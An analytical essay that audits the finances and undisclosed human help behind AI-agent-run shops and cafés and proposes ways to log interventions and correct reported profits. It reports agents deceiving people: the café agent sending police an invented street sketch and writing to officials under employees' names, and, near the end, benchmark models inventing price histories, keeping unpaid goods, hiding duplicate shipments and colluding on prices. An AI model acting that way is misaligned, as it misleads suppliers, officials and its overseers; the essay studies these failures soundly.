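KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April that Luna predicted the shop would turn a profit in three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Four months after opening, the shop had still not made a profit.

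| When | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Before opening | Budget of $100,000 |
| Late April | Loss of $13,000 since opening |
| Mid-August | Balance of $61,186 |
| Mid-September | Balance of about $60,000 |
| December 2 | $26,247.21 on the checkout screen, without an explanation |

Estimating the shop's wages helps show whether these figures include them. In the spring, Andon Market's website listed opening hours totaling 56 a week. Employees sometimes worked alone, so one clerk at a time is a reasonable minimum. At $22 to $24 an hour, that clerk costs between $5,300 and $5,800 a month before payroll taxes. Wages and rent together come to about $13,000 a month, not including stock.

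Luna's balance fell much too slowly for her account to have paid for all of that. It dropped by only about $1,200 between mid-August and mid-September. To pay the rent and one clerk from the same account, the shop would have needed nearly $12,000 in sales that month, and more to replace the goods it sold. Yet the SFGate reporter whom Slashdot quotes found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon, and wrote that revenue was far below the shop's token cost, the cost of running the AI model.

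Andon Labs was therefore very probably paying the rent, the wages or both from another source. One month is weak evidence, because SFGate's figure is rounded and the August balance may have been a few weeks old, but the longer period supports the same conclusion. If the April loss left Luna with about $87,000, the balance then fell by about $26,000 in just under four months, when the rent alone would have been about $28,000. Paying some rent in advance could explain part of the gap, but it would not account for the wages.

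So the $40,000 that Luna had used up by September is a poor measure of the shop's losses. Five months of rent and one clerk would come to about $65,000, and the shop also had to pay for stock, building work and the AI model. Sales would offset some of this, but not much if they did not cover the cost of the model.

The latest figure is harder to interpret. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published on December 2, includes a photograph of the checkout tablet with $26,247.21 on a green button. If that is Luna's balance, it had fallen by about $34,000 in eleven weeks, or roughly $13,000 a month. This is close to the estimated cost of rent and one clerk, so Andon Labs might have started charging those costs to Luna, but a large Christmas stock order could also explain the drop. If the figure is the shop's total sales since April, sales averaged about $110 a day, less than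 half of the rent.

The tablet also lists Luna's model as Claude Fable 5.2. In April it was Claude Sonnet 4.6. In August, Stan reported that it was Sonnet 4.6, while The Star reported Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs has therefore changed the model managing the shop at least once during trading, and perhaps twice. Even a complete set of accounts would cover more than one model, with each new one taking over the stock, staff and cash left by the last.

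The balance probably leaves out the time of Andon Labs' own staff, who answered Luna's requests to the Board, repaired its tools and handled the dismissal. If this took a modest five hours a week at $60 an hour, it would add about $1,300 a month to the shop's costs. Some of the work, such as replaying the dismissal with other models, was research that an ordinary shop would not need, but any shop would need its checkout repaired.

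### Permits and signatures in Stockholm

Andon Labs also signed the lease for its café in Stockholm before handing the business to its agent, Mona. Daily Sabah reports that the company told Mona to make a profit, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself, but to ask if it needed new tools. Mona then arranged electricity and internet contracts and obtained permits for serving food and outdoor seating.

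Mona did a good deal of administration, but it is not a legal person, so it can't hold the lease or a permit, or employ a barista. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* notes that the café's website names a company, Vectorview AB, as its operator. The table separates what Mona did from what a person or company had to provide.

| Step | Mona's part | The human or legal part |
|---|---|---|
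| Lease | Ran the premises afterwards | Andon Labs signed |
| Electricity and internet | Arranged the contracts | A company had to be the customer |
| Food permit | Obtained it | The operating company is responsible for the food |
| Outdoor seating | Applied, with a sketch of the street | Police officials had to deal with the application |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and chose | A company had to be the employer |

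Many Swedish authorities and banks also ask people to identify themselves with BankID, an electronic identity that banks issue to individuals. Mona cannot have one, so a person would have had to complete any step that required it. That person might have spent a minute on the step without exercising any judgment, or might have read the application and noticed a mistake.

Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* reports that Mona applied for outdoor seating by sending the police an invented sketch of a street it had never seen. Nobody seems to have caught the mistake. PYMNTS reported that Mona also wrote to city officials under the names of two employees.

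The officials' time is a kind of human work that the office trials barely involved. Suppliers and the police were not operators, customers or staff, and had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The café did not pay for the extra work, so its accounts would not show how often an official had to write back.

Petersson said at a Fortune conference that the café had attracted the attention of Swedish labor inspectors and passed their inspection. Lichtenberg, who reported the remarks, does not say who dealt with the inspectors. The result is good evidence that the workplace met the rules, but it is less informative about whether Mona or the employees made sure of it.

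### Eggs, tomatoes and bread

In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week's orders. Mona ordered 120 eggs, but the café had no stove to cook them on. When the staff told Mona this, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches.

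The staff put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. The Tico Times' *Sweden Experiments with a Cafe Run Entirely by AI* (2026) lists 10 liters of olive oil, 9 liters of coconut milk and 6,000 napkins among them. Kajetan, a barista, pointed out that nothing on the menu needed the oil, the coconut milk or the canned tomatoes. Mona had also designed the menu, so it was buying ingredients without checking its own dishes.

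The baristas could do little about purchases, because the money had already been spent by the time the goods arrived. They were more useful when a mistake had not yet reached the customers. Their one message explaining the problem with the eggs may have prevented damage to an oven or injury to a barista. The office trials rarely needed this kind of correction, because a snack machine has no equipment that a bad instruction could make dangerous.

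Bread caused a more regular problem. Sprudge, a coffee news site, reports that Mona sometimes ordered too much from the bakery and at other times missed the ordering deadline. When the deadline was missed, the staff took sandwiches off the menu. Baristas in any café might have to make this small management decision after a manager's mistake. The café still loses the sandwich sales, and its accounts don't show the loss when a customer buys only a coffee.

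The café's baristas depended less on Mona than Andon Market's clerks did on Luna. Customers could order from Mona by phone or directly from a barista, so the baristas could keep selling coffee regardless of what Mona was doing. At Andon Market, an SFGate reporter who tried to buy an Olipop from a clerk had to pick up the telephone and explain to Luna that it was a soda, not a lollipop.

Mona also sent employees messages outside working hours, which Sprudge describes as unacceptable in a Swedish workplace. If the staff answered them without pay, the café received some management help for free. Paying for that time would be a real expense, though a small one for a few messages.

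The café's record is more useful than the office machines' in one respect, because the staff displayed Mona's bad purchases, such as the napkins, on a shelf where customers and reporters could see them. Helpers at the office machines could have corrected an agent's mistakes without anyone else knowing. The café's display still left out the mistakes that a barista had talked Mona out of making.

### What the café earned and spent

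PYMNTS reported in a headline that the café's business had boomed. The café had taken in 44,000 kronor in two weeks, about $4,659, or a little over $330 a day if it opened every day. That is respectable for a small new café, but it is revenue, not profit. If a barista costs 200 kronor an hour including payroll taxes, and one is on duty for 50 hours a week, two weeks of staffing would cost 20,000 kronor, nearly half of the sales, before paying for coffee, milk or rent.

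Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* puts the starting budget at $21,000 and reports that most of it went on one-time setup costs. After two weeks, the café had sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left. Mona had therefore spent more than $21,700 if the sales went into the same account as the budget, or more than $16,000 if they did not. The setup costs make these weeks look worse than the café's ordinary trade, so they should not be used to estimate a yearly loss.

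The reported figures do not show whether the café's rent and baristas' wages came out of its budget. Those costs could explain why the budget fell so quickly, but so could spending on equipment and furniture. The evidence that some costs were left out of the balance is much stronger for Andon Market, where the rent is public and the balance hardly changed for a month.

### Zero human "decision-makers"

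According to Lichtenberg, Petersson claims that these businesses have zero human "decision-makers". Andon Labs' profile on the website of Y Combinator, one of its investors, has a similar slogan about organizations "without humans in the loop".

The phrase is fairly accurate for the routine choices. Luna and Mona chose the stock, and a person with good retail judgment would not have bought so many candles or so much coconut milk for them. Luna also set the prices, opening hours and pay. Unlike the office machines' purchases, these decisions took effect without a person completing each one, so the agents are mostly responsible for the results.

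Andon Labs was a decision-maker in the dismissal because it could have refused to act on the agent's recommendation, even though it didn't. It had also decided that the lateness had gone on long enough and asked the question that led to the recommendation. The company was right to keep the power to refuse, since an agent that had forgotten its own handbook should not be able to fire someone alone.

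Employees made decisions too. Felix, a clerk, told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store". He said Luna tracked deliveries and wrote to suppliers while he and his colleagues did the physical work. He sometimes ignored an instruction to check something in the back because it would leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. Even so, he considered Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off. Good clerks in ordinary shops use their judgment in the same way, so this is weak evidence that Luna was not in charge, but stronger evidence that humans made some of the decisions.

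The founders also made at least one decision that must have affected every sale. They told the Times that they had left out price tags so that customers would have to talk to Luna. Shoppers had to use a telephone receiver both to ask the price of an item and to pay for it. This was useful for an experiment about an AI shopkeeper, and some visitors must have come for that, but it probably discouraged purchases. The founders therefore bear some of the blame for the shop's poor sales, and a human manager would also have had trouble under the same rule.

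## What was disclosed and what was left unrecorded

Neither Andon Labs nor Anthropic has published a full list of what people did in any of the trials, so readers have to rely on the companies' general descriptions of the human help. A full list would make it easy to check Petersson's claim that Andon Labs' businesses have no human decision-makers.

### Three descriptions of the help

In August 2025, Andon Labs wrote that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention from the Andon Labs team." The word "despite" implies that the company thought the agents would have done even worse alone. "Regular" is vague enough to cover both one reminder a week for each of the seven machines and ten messages a day for each, which comes to 490 a week.

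In the same report, Andon Labs wrote that the agents "make all business decisions", including what to stock and which suppliers to use. That statement is consistent with the mildest kind of intervention, in which a person asks a question and the agent reconsiders, but not with a human reviewer rejecting the agent's email to MIT.

In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that the agents in phase two "still needed a great deal of human support." Its two examples were delivering and stacking the goods, and getting the agents out of awkward situations with customers. Anthropic described people approving purchases and rebuilding the software elsewhere in the report, so the total amount of human support was probably larger than the two examples suggest.

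Petersson was much more favorable at a Fortune conference in June 2026. He said the vending machine had improved so much in a year that "I don't actually think humans can do much better." This doesn't contradict the earlier statements, because the models had changed in the meantime. His claim may well be true in a limited sense, since even an excellent human manager might add little to a snack fridge's profit.

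To test Petersson's comparison of the agent with a human manager, someone would have to give a person a similar machine, similar customers and the same access to Andon Labs' staff. The only published human result comes from one person's single attempt at the original Vending-Bench simulation. Petersson also did not say how much help the agent still received. If people were still repairing its tools and sorting out its mistakes, he was comparing a human manager with an agent and its helpers. A person with a checklist would probably have handled the conference orders that Lichtenberg describes better than Vendo did.

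### What is missing for each trial

In the table below, "published" means that a total or a complete list is public. "Described" means that someone has described the work without giving full numbers, and "not found" means that the work does not seem to appear in any public account of the trial.

| Trial | Hours of physical work | Purchases refused | Corrections | Resets | Software changes | Full accounts |
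|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Described | Not found | Described | Not found | Described | Not found |
| Andon Labs' seven machines, to August 2025 | Described | Described | Described | Not found | Described | Not found |
| Project Vend, phase two | Described | Not found | Described | Described | Described | Not found |
| Wall Street Journal newsroom | Described | Not found | Not found | Not found | Described | Not found |
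| Andon Market | Described | Not found | Described | Not found | Described | Not found |
| Andon Café | Described | Not found | Described | Not found | Described | Not found |

Nothing in the table counts as published. The software changes in phase two come closest. Anthropic explained most of them and marked on its profit chart when Claudius received its customer database and when the additional machines opened, but it did not provide a complete list with dates. At Andon Market, the opening hours give a rough minimum for the time clerks worked, but not for the time Andon Labs staff spent.

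Resets are the least documented form of intervention. Andon Labs wrote in August 2025 that it had seen no agent refuse to "undergo maintenance or be shut down", which suggests that its staff had done maintenance on at least some agents. It did not explain what the maintenance involved, which could have been anything from a routine restart to clearing an agent's memory.

Andon Market is the most open about its sales. Monitors inside the shop show them to the exact dollar, according to the SFGate article that Slashdot quotes. The published figures for its costs, however, are ambiguous. Some coverage of the shop's first weeks described $13,000 as its loss, while Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* described about $13,000 as the amount Luna had spent on running it. If the shop had spent $13,000 and sold $5,000 worth of goods, for example, it would have lost only $8,000.

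The agents' own messages are not a reliable substitute for accounts. In one message Anthropic published, Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive, set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter and gave the current total as $2,649.20 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25. Subtracting that total from the target gives $12,350.80, a difference of $63.55 from the stated gap. The discrepancy is small, but anyone reconstructing a shop's results from such messages could not tell which figure was wrong.

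### Why the numbers matter

Anthropic's first report emphasized an agent's ability to work without human intervention. The most direct test of that ability would be how long the agent goes between interventions. If Claudius had needed help every two hours in April 2025 and only every two weeks by October, that would have been an important result even if the shop had made no more money. If it needed just as much help in October as in April, the higher profits would be much weaker evidence of progress.

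Anthropic published figures on its AI chief executive, Seymour Cash. For example, it reported that after Seymour Cash took over, the number of free items fell by half and the number of store credits doubled. It could evidently have kept similar counts for the people supervising both agents, who must have been at least as important to the results, but it published none.

The gap has also begun to matter to people outside the experiments. Pion, Andon Labs' new platform, lets customers hand a business over to agents with access to email, banking and a phone. Anyone on the waiting list would want to know how many hours a week they would spend supervising the agents. Andon Labs has run such businesses for more than a year, so it is better placed than almost anyone to tell them.

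### What the operators volunteered

The operators themselves disclosed most of the known failures, which suggests that they wanted to do more than advertise their agents. Andon Labs published the Happy Hour conversations and the invented safety inspection, and Anthropic published the blue blazer episode and the illegal onion contract. Willison found the story of the café's 120 eggs in Andon Labs' own blog post.

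Andon Labs wrote that it aimed to "expose safety problems before they can cause widespread harm", and Anthropic called Project Vend a "free-form experiment". The trials were not meant to prove that the shops could make money, and expecting audited accounts from a small company running such an experiment would be unreasonable.

This is a good excuse for the incomplete accounts but a weaker one for the missing record of interventions. How often people have to intervene is a finding about an agent's safety. It is particularly relevant to Andon Labs, whose Y Combinator profile includes the line "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." A list of what the company's reviewers caught and missed would be some of the best evidence for or against that view.

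The incidents operators choose to report are also a biased sample. Andon Labs' August 2025 report contains eight memorable examples from seven machines. If an agent got stuck on an order and someone restarted it in two minutes, the incident would be too dull to include. Yet such small repairs may have taken more staff time than all the memorable failures combined.

Outsiders have revealed some of the more routine problems. Stan describes a visit to Andon Market in June 2026 by John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital. They wanted to buy two mugs, but Luna was offline and the clerk had no authority to take payment in any form. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, as payment links failed and Luna sometimes did not reply. When the mugs arrived, they were broken. It is unclear who brought Luna back online or how long the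 shop had been unable to sell anything.

### The request for a log

Soon after Andon Market opened, a commenter on Hacker News asked Andon Labs to list every interaction between its developers and the model. The commenter wanted the company to separate the results of human steering from decisions the model made without influence from its developers or instructions.

The second part of the request cannot be met literally, because an agent's instructions influence everything it does. Luna, for example, opened a shop because people had told it to. Andon Labs could instead publish the standing instructions once, as part of the setup, and then log only what people did afterwards.

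Luna answered with a few examples of decisions it had made alone and one repair it had needed. It also wrote that it made "dozens of decisions daily". That would be at least 300 in the 13 days since the shop had opened, so the examples covered very few of them.

Another commenter had heard that Andon Labs was preparing an interface that would let the public follow its agents. As of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have published a complete log or a count of interventions. The closest thing is the set of conversations about the dismissal in August. They are valuable because they show how its staff prompted Luna, but they cover only one decision.

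Without a log, people can make opposite claims about the same shop. Luna wrote in April that most of its decisions happened without human input, while Stan wrote in August that every important decision had followed a human prompt. Stan's claim is probably too strong, since Luna seems to have chosen the stock and the staff without a separate prompt for each choice. Luna's claim may hold for most decisions by count, but not for the most important ones.

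Andon Labs may have good reasons for not publishing every message. The conversations contain customers' names and details of employees' attendance, and pranksters could learn from them which tricks work. But a monthly count of interventions by type would reveal none of that.

### Self-driving cars and Just Walk Out

California has tried something similar with self-driving cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies that test them on public roads to report each year how far they drove and how often a failure or safety concern ended autonomous driving. Companies also had to give the cause each time and state whether the car or a person ended it. These counts are easy to misread because one company may test on empty suburban roads and another in city traffic, and a cautious test driver takes over more often than a careless one. The definition of a takeover matters even more.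 For 2018, Apple reported roughly one takeover per mile, but it also said that under a narrower definition its cars had recently gone about 2,000 miles between "important" ones. The department has since been moving away from the general count, and rules it proposed in April 2025 put more emphasis on specific problems, such as system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck on the road. Intervention counts from a vending trial would need the same care, since an operator who steps in early to prevent small mistakes would appear to have a worse agent than one who lets them happen.

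The dispute over Amazon's Just Walk Out checkout shows what can happen when a company does not publish such a count. Customers take what they want and leave, and the system uses cameras and sensors to work out the bill. In April 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that about 700 of every 1,000 Just Walk Out sales had needed human review in 2022, and that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system. Amazon called this inaccurate and said that the workers mainly labeled video to improve the software, and checked only a small minority of purchases, when the system was unsure. Part of the disagreement may be about the word "review", which could cover both labeling video after the customer has paid, to train the system, and deciding what goes on the receipt, which the system was supposed to do itself. Amazon's denial did not include a figure for the second kind of work,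 so shoppers could not judge whose account was more accurate. "Regular intervention" at a vending machine is ambiguous in the same way, because it could mean improving the agent for future use or making a current decision for it.

### The smallest useful record

The operators could avoid most of these problems by recording each intervention in one line with seven fields. The last column of the table shows how much of this is available for one of the better-known incidents, in which an agent agreed to resell MacBooks for $5 each.

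| Field | What to write down | What is known about the MacBooks |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date and time | Before the end of August 2025 |
| Trigger | Agent's request, customer's complaint, automated alert or routine check | Unknown |
| Who acted | Operator, customer or hired worker | Unknown, if anyone did |
| Type | Physical work, approval or refusal, correction, reset or rebuild | Either a refusal or nothing |
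| Minutes spent | Including time spent reading and investigating | Unknown |
| Money at stake | The most the shop could realistically have lost | Unknown, because the number of laptops is not public |
| What the agent would have done | The action it was about to take | Presumably ordered the laptops |

Much of this would require no extra work. The AI model that searched the agents' histories for misbehavior could also have listed every message from Andon Labs' staff. People would still have to write down what the histories leave out, such as visits to the fridge and time spent reading conversations. An operator who logged 20 interventions a day, at 30 seconds each, would spend ten minutes a day on the log.

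Operators should record some forms of influence only once. Andon Labs' agents, for example, received a scheduled daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions. Nobody had to decide to send it, so the operators should record it as part of the software. Counting it as a daily correction would make an agent that ran for a month without human intervention appear to have needed help 30 times.

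The amount of money at stake is easy to exaggerate. For the Happy Hour, the entry should list the roughly $1,000 the agent was able to spend, with a note about the store credit, rather than the cost of everything the agent had promised.

The hardest thing to know is what the agent would have done without intervention. When operators refuse a purchase, they can save the request first. Reminders are more difficult because the agent might have noticed its mistake a minute later anyway. Andon Labs could sometimes test this by replaying the situation, as it did with other models after the dismissal. If its staff restored the agent's state, left out the reminder and ran the scene ten times, they would see how often the agent corrected itself. This would only be an estimate, since real customers might have responded differently, but it would be better than a guess from whoever had stepped in.

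The operators would also need to log days when nobody intervened. Otherwise, a blank week could mean either that the agent had managed alone or that people had intervened but been too busy to record it.

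## How to discount the reported results

Anyone deciding whether to open an AI-run shop needs to know what it would earn after paying for all its help. To judge the AI agent, readers also need to know how many of the shop's decisions the agent made itself. Simple arithmetic can correct the profit, at least in principle, but the agent's share of the decisions is best given as a range because decisions have no common unit.

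### A formula for profit

The correction starts from the result that the operators reported:

adjusted result = R − (u × w) − S − V + H

R is the reported profit or loss. The shop received u hours of unpaid work, and w is the imputed wage, the market price of an hour of that work. S stands for other subsidies, such as free space, equipment and use of the AI model. V is the avoided loss, the money the shop would have lost if nobody had stopped or reversed a decision. H is the loss caused by customers who were more hostile than an ordinary shop's, so it is added back.

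Warnings from helpful customers belong in V. Profit from purchases that people made only because an AI ran the shop belongs in S.

| Term | What is public for the office machines of 2025 |
|---|---|
| R | Charts and general statements, but no ledger |
| u | No totals |
| w | No rate, though clerks at Andon Market earn $22 to $24 an hour |
| S | Free office space and a laser etching machine, without prices |
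| V | Enough to set limits for a few incidents |
| H | No figure, except that the newsroom machine lost $1,000 or more |

Use of the model may be one of the largest subsidies. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven agents each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue and had used about $2,800 worth of model time, compared with $360 spent on real transactions. That is about $400 of model time per agent in three days, a fifth of what the average Andon Labs vending machine had sold in total by August 2025. A vending agent that mostly waits for messages probably costs much less per day, but neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has published the figure. Anthropic makes Claude and so pays less than its customers do. S should include model use at the list price, because an ordinary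 vending company would pay that.

Space costs less but still matters. At Vending-Bench's rate of $2 a day, space for a real machine would cost $200 over 100 days, or 10 percent of the average machine's $2,000 in sales.

### Charging for the same help twice

Hours that Andon Labs billed to the shop at a realistic rate do not belong in u. If it charged less than the market wage, the right adjustment is only the difference:

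hours × (market wage − fee paid)

At a wage of $30 and a fee of $10, for example, each hour of restocking would reduce the result by another $20.

Supervision is also easy to count twice, by subtracting both the supervisor's wages and the losses the supervisor prevented. If a supervisor is paid $30 for an hour spent stopping an order that would have lost $1,000, the shop has either a $30 expense with the supervisor or a $1,000 loss without one. Subtracting both amounts would describe a shop that paid the supervisor and lost the $1,000 anyway.

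Each intervention should go into either u or V. An estimate of what the shop would earn with the same help at market prices should include the supervisor's time in u. An estimate of what it would earn with nobody watching should instead include in V the loss that the supervisor prevented. The restocker's hours belong in u in both cases, since a shop cannot do without restocking.

### How many hours the sales would pay for

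Andon Labs' sales figures for August 2025 show how little paid work a snack business can support. The company reported sales of just over $14,000 from seven machines but did not publish what the goods cost. At an illustrative gross margin of 30 percent, about $4,200 would be left for everything else after paying for the goods. That would cover 140 hours of work at $30 an hour, or 20 hours per machine since it opened, with nothing left for other expenses.

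More generally, the break-even number of hours per machine is

$2,000 × gross margin ÷ hourly wage

where $2,000 is the average machine's sales. The result depends heavily on both assumptions.

| Gross margin | At $20 an hour | At $30 an hour | At $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 hours | 7 hours | 3 hours |
| 30% | 30 hours | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| 50% | 50 hours | 33 hours | 17 hours |

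A 50 percent margin is optimistic. The figure comes from a message in Anthropic's phase two report where Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive, banned any price with a lower margin, but the agents did not reliably follow such rules. The $60 column is a guess at the cost of an engineer's time, which would apply to repairs and much of the monitoring.

If the average machine had been open for ten weeks, 20 hours would be two hours a week. In that time somebody would have to buy the goods, carry them in, pay refunds and read the agent's conversations. A $3 can of Coke with a 30 percent margin earns 90 cents, enough for less than two minutes of work at $30 an hour. A $100 special order at the same margin would pay for an hour, but somebody would also have to buy and deliver it separately, and perhaps refund it.

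The sums are similar for phase two. At a 30 percent margin, meeting Seymour Cash's quarterly sales target of $15,000 would have brought in $4,500, enough to pay for 150 hours of human labor at $30 an hour. That is between 11 and 12 hours a week across all the machines. When Seymour Cash wrote the message, the business had reached less than a fifth of the target.

Andon Labs had seen no meaningful profit by August 2025, so R was near zero or negative. Most of the adjustments would lower it further. The machines would have made money on ordinary terms only if they lost more to hostile customers than they gained from unpaid work, subsidies and avoided losses. That is possible for a machine whose users tried to fool it several times a day, but there is no published evidence of losses that large outside the newsroom.

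The formula changes the reported loss most at Andon Market, where the balance very probably left out the rent, the wages or both. The shop's balance fell by $1,200 between mid-August and mid-September 2026. If Andon Labs paid separately for one clerk, the real loss was at least $6,500. If it paid the rent as well, the loss was as much as $14,500. Neither figure includes the cost of using the model or the time of Andon Labs' own staff.

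### The Happy Hour as an avoided loss

The Happy Hour agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost $493,345, but it could not spend more than its balance of about $1,001. The avoided loss is therefore much closer to $1,001.

The cash at risk may even have been about $1 rather than $1,001. The agent told Andon Labs that it risked bankruptcy "without Ben's investment", meaning the $1,000 that Ben had apparently paid with the store credit he was buying, and it may have added that $1,000 to its balance by mistake.

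Promises have no such limit, because an agent can make them without spending anything. Andon Labs put the direct loss from Ben's credit at $49,000, but that is the credit's face value. At a 30 percent margin, the goods to redeem the remaining $48,987 would have cost the shop about $34,000.

Whether breaking a promise costs money depends on who is responsible for it. A company that is responsible for its vending agent's promises might have to refund customers or buy some of the goods itself. A court would probably not make it deliver a Tesla Cybertruck for $1, since the buyer must have known the price was a mistake. It would be more awkward to refuse someone who had bought $50 of credit for $1. In an office experiment, canceling everything probably did little more than disappoint some colleagues.

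The same test shrinks the other well-known incidents.

| Incident | Amount mentioned | Likely limit on the cash loss |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Hour | $493,345 in promised goods | About $1,001 |
| MacBooks for $5 each | Not published | Roughly the agent's balance |
| Onion contract | $260 | $60, within the price range the agent had found |
| Email to MIT | A pretend budget of $1 million | Nothing |

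An agent with $1,001 could have bought perhaps one MacBook to sell for $5. The documented interventions at Andon Labs' seven machines therefore probably saved at most about $2,000 in cash. That is still a lot for businesses that might have had $4,200 left after paying for their goods, and the undocumented interventions would add to the amount saved.

### The chance of a loss

For a past result, V should also reflect how likely the loss was without the intervention. If there was a 50 percent chance that the Happy Hour agent would have corrected its mistake in time, the intervention was worth about $500 rather than $1,001.

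The chance matters even more in estimating what an unsupervised machine would earn in future. Suppose that a machine sells $200 worth of goods a week at a 30 percent margin, which leaves $60. If it has a 5 percent chance each week of a mistake that costs $1,000, the expected loss is

0.05 × $1,000 = $50 a week

and only $10 remains to pay for restocking and everything else. A supervisor who could prevent all such mistakes would be worth up to $50 a week.

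A short trial might never show this risk. If such a mistake has a 5 percent chance of happening each week, the chance of getting through a ten-week trial without one is about 60 percent, and the chance of getting through a year is only about 7 percent. So a few months without one would be weak evidence that a machine could run unsupervised, even if nobody had intervened.

The possible loss also grows with the money the agent controls. Luna, the agent at Andon Market, started with about a hundred times as much as the Happy Hour agent, so a mistake that was merely amusing in an office could put a shop out of business.

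### Why no percentage describes the agent's share

A claim that an agent made 95 percent of a shop's decisions can overstate its contribution, because some decisions matter much more than others. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 routine choices worth $1 each, and a person stops one purchase that would have lost $3,000. The agent made 99.9 percent of the decisions, but the person's single refusal was worth three times as much as all the agent's choices together.

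The count also depends on what someone treats as one decision. Setting prices for 40 snacks could be one decision or 40. Including Seymour Cash's hundreds of rulings on requests for lenient treatment would make the phase two business look more independent of people, although most of those rulings gave money away.

Weighting decisions by money does not solve the problem, because it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, such as what phase two would have earned with the old model.

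An upper and a lower bound represent the agent's contribution more accurately than a single figure. The upper bound counts everything the agent proposed, whether or not a person later approved it. The lower bound counts only decisions that took effect without a person having a normal opportunity to step in, such as when a purchase waits for approval. If every possible intervention counted as an opportunity, the lower bound would always be zero, because the operators could have switched the agent off at any moment.

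Both bounds include bad decisions. The upper bound attributes the onion contract and the $5 MacBooks to the agents, even though neither deal went through.

### Bounds for three trials

| Trial | Within the lower bound | Added by the upper bound | Outside both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one | Checkout prices, discounts, promises to customers | Choice of goods, suppliers and quantities | Tools, instructions, the idea of pre-orders |
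| Phase two | Most prices, discounts and store credits | Purchases, merchandise, the onion contract | Choice of chief executive, compulsory checks, change of model |
| Andon Market | Card purchases, prices, most shifts | Choice of staff, the recommendation to dismiss a worker | Lease, absence of price tags, the decision to raise the worker's lateness |

In phase one, the range of what can be credited to Claudius is much wider for buying than for selling. Andon Labs' staff read every order before filling it, so at the lower bound none of the buying counts as Claudius's own work. But nobody had to approve the price of the metal cubes, so Claudius is responsible for its worst result even at the lower bound. Crediting people with more of the buying would therefore not improve its record as a shopkeeper.

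Phase two is harder to judge because its best result, that weeks with a negative margin nearly disappeared, depends on both buying and selling. Claudius set better prices, most of which took effect without approval, but it did so under a rule the operators had written, and a person still checked every purchase. The result suggests that the agents handled routine sales well with the procedures they had. It is much weaker evidence that they could have designed those procedures or avoided a ruinous order.

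At Andon Market, the bounds are close together for ordinary trade. Luna could apparently buy stock without a person's approval, so the unsold candles and the 1,000 toilet seat covers are its own mistakes. The bounds are far apart for personnel. Luna chose its staff, but Andon Labs employed them, and Luna recommended the dismissal only after repeated prompting. The upper bound generously counts that recommendation as Luna's proposal.

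### Vending-Bench 2 as a check

A simulation can test how the agents perform without help from staff. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent again starts with $500 but runs its business for a full year. Its instructions state that the company "will not provide any additional help or support". If the agent cannot pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early.

The agents now do well at this. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave these averages in September. The last column shows how much work the profit would pay for at $30 an hour.

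| Model | Final balance | Profit | Hours of work a week it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $15,015 | 9.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $13,928 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $10,682 | 6.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $10,037 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,735 | 5.6 |

Even the lowest of these profits would pay someone for several hours a week to restock one machine. This supports the idea that a current model can buy, price and reorder for a year without a person correcting it. It also suggests that the 2025 office results understate what newer models could do.

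Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. That is four times the best score an agent achieved here. Petersson told Latent Space in 2026 that the models were still "way worse" than a decent human at the task, though he called the human figure a best guess. This seems at odds with his remark in June that humans could not do much better than the office machine. Both could be true if a small office fridge leaves little room for improvement, while the simulation rewards patient negotiation with suppliers.

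The scores may or may not include the cost of the model. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that the original benchmark left it out. An online summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, lists a price of $100 per million output tokens (the small pieces of text a model produces) among the terms in the new version's instructions. Andon Labs reports that a run uses 60 to 100 million output tokens, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000 at that price. If the simulation already deducts this, subtracting the model's cost again would be another double count.

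### What the simulation leaves out

Vending-Bench 2 has difficult suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, but Andon Labs' description doesn't mention anything like the long conversations in which office customers wore the agents down. A high score is therefore weak evidence about V or H in an office where people enjoy fooling the agent.

The simulation also makes physical work too easy. It automatically adds deliveries to the agent's inventory, whereas in the newsroom Stern had to count the goods. Simulated customers are also simpler than real ones. In the original version, a language model estimated how strongly demand for each product would respond to its price, and a formula then calculated the sales. Real customers can get bored or find the same drink free in the next fridge.

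A real business might not be able to keep some of the reported profit. Andon Labs found that all three models it tested in September deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A real supplier could demand payment or stop delivering. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a version of the test where agents compete, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Real competitors who agree on prices risk prosecution. An honest supervisor might therefore reduce a shop's reported profit, which would make V negative in the short term.

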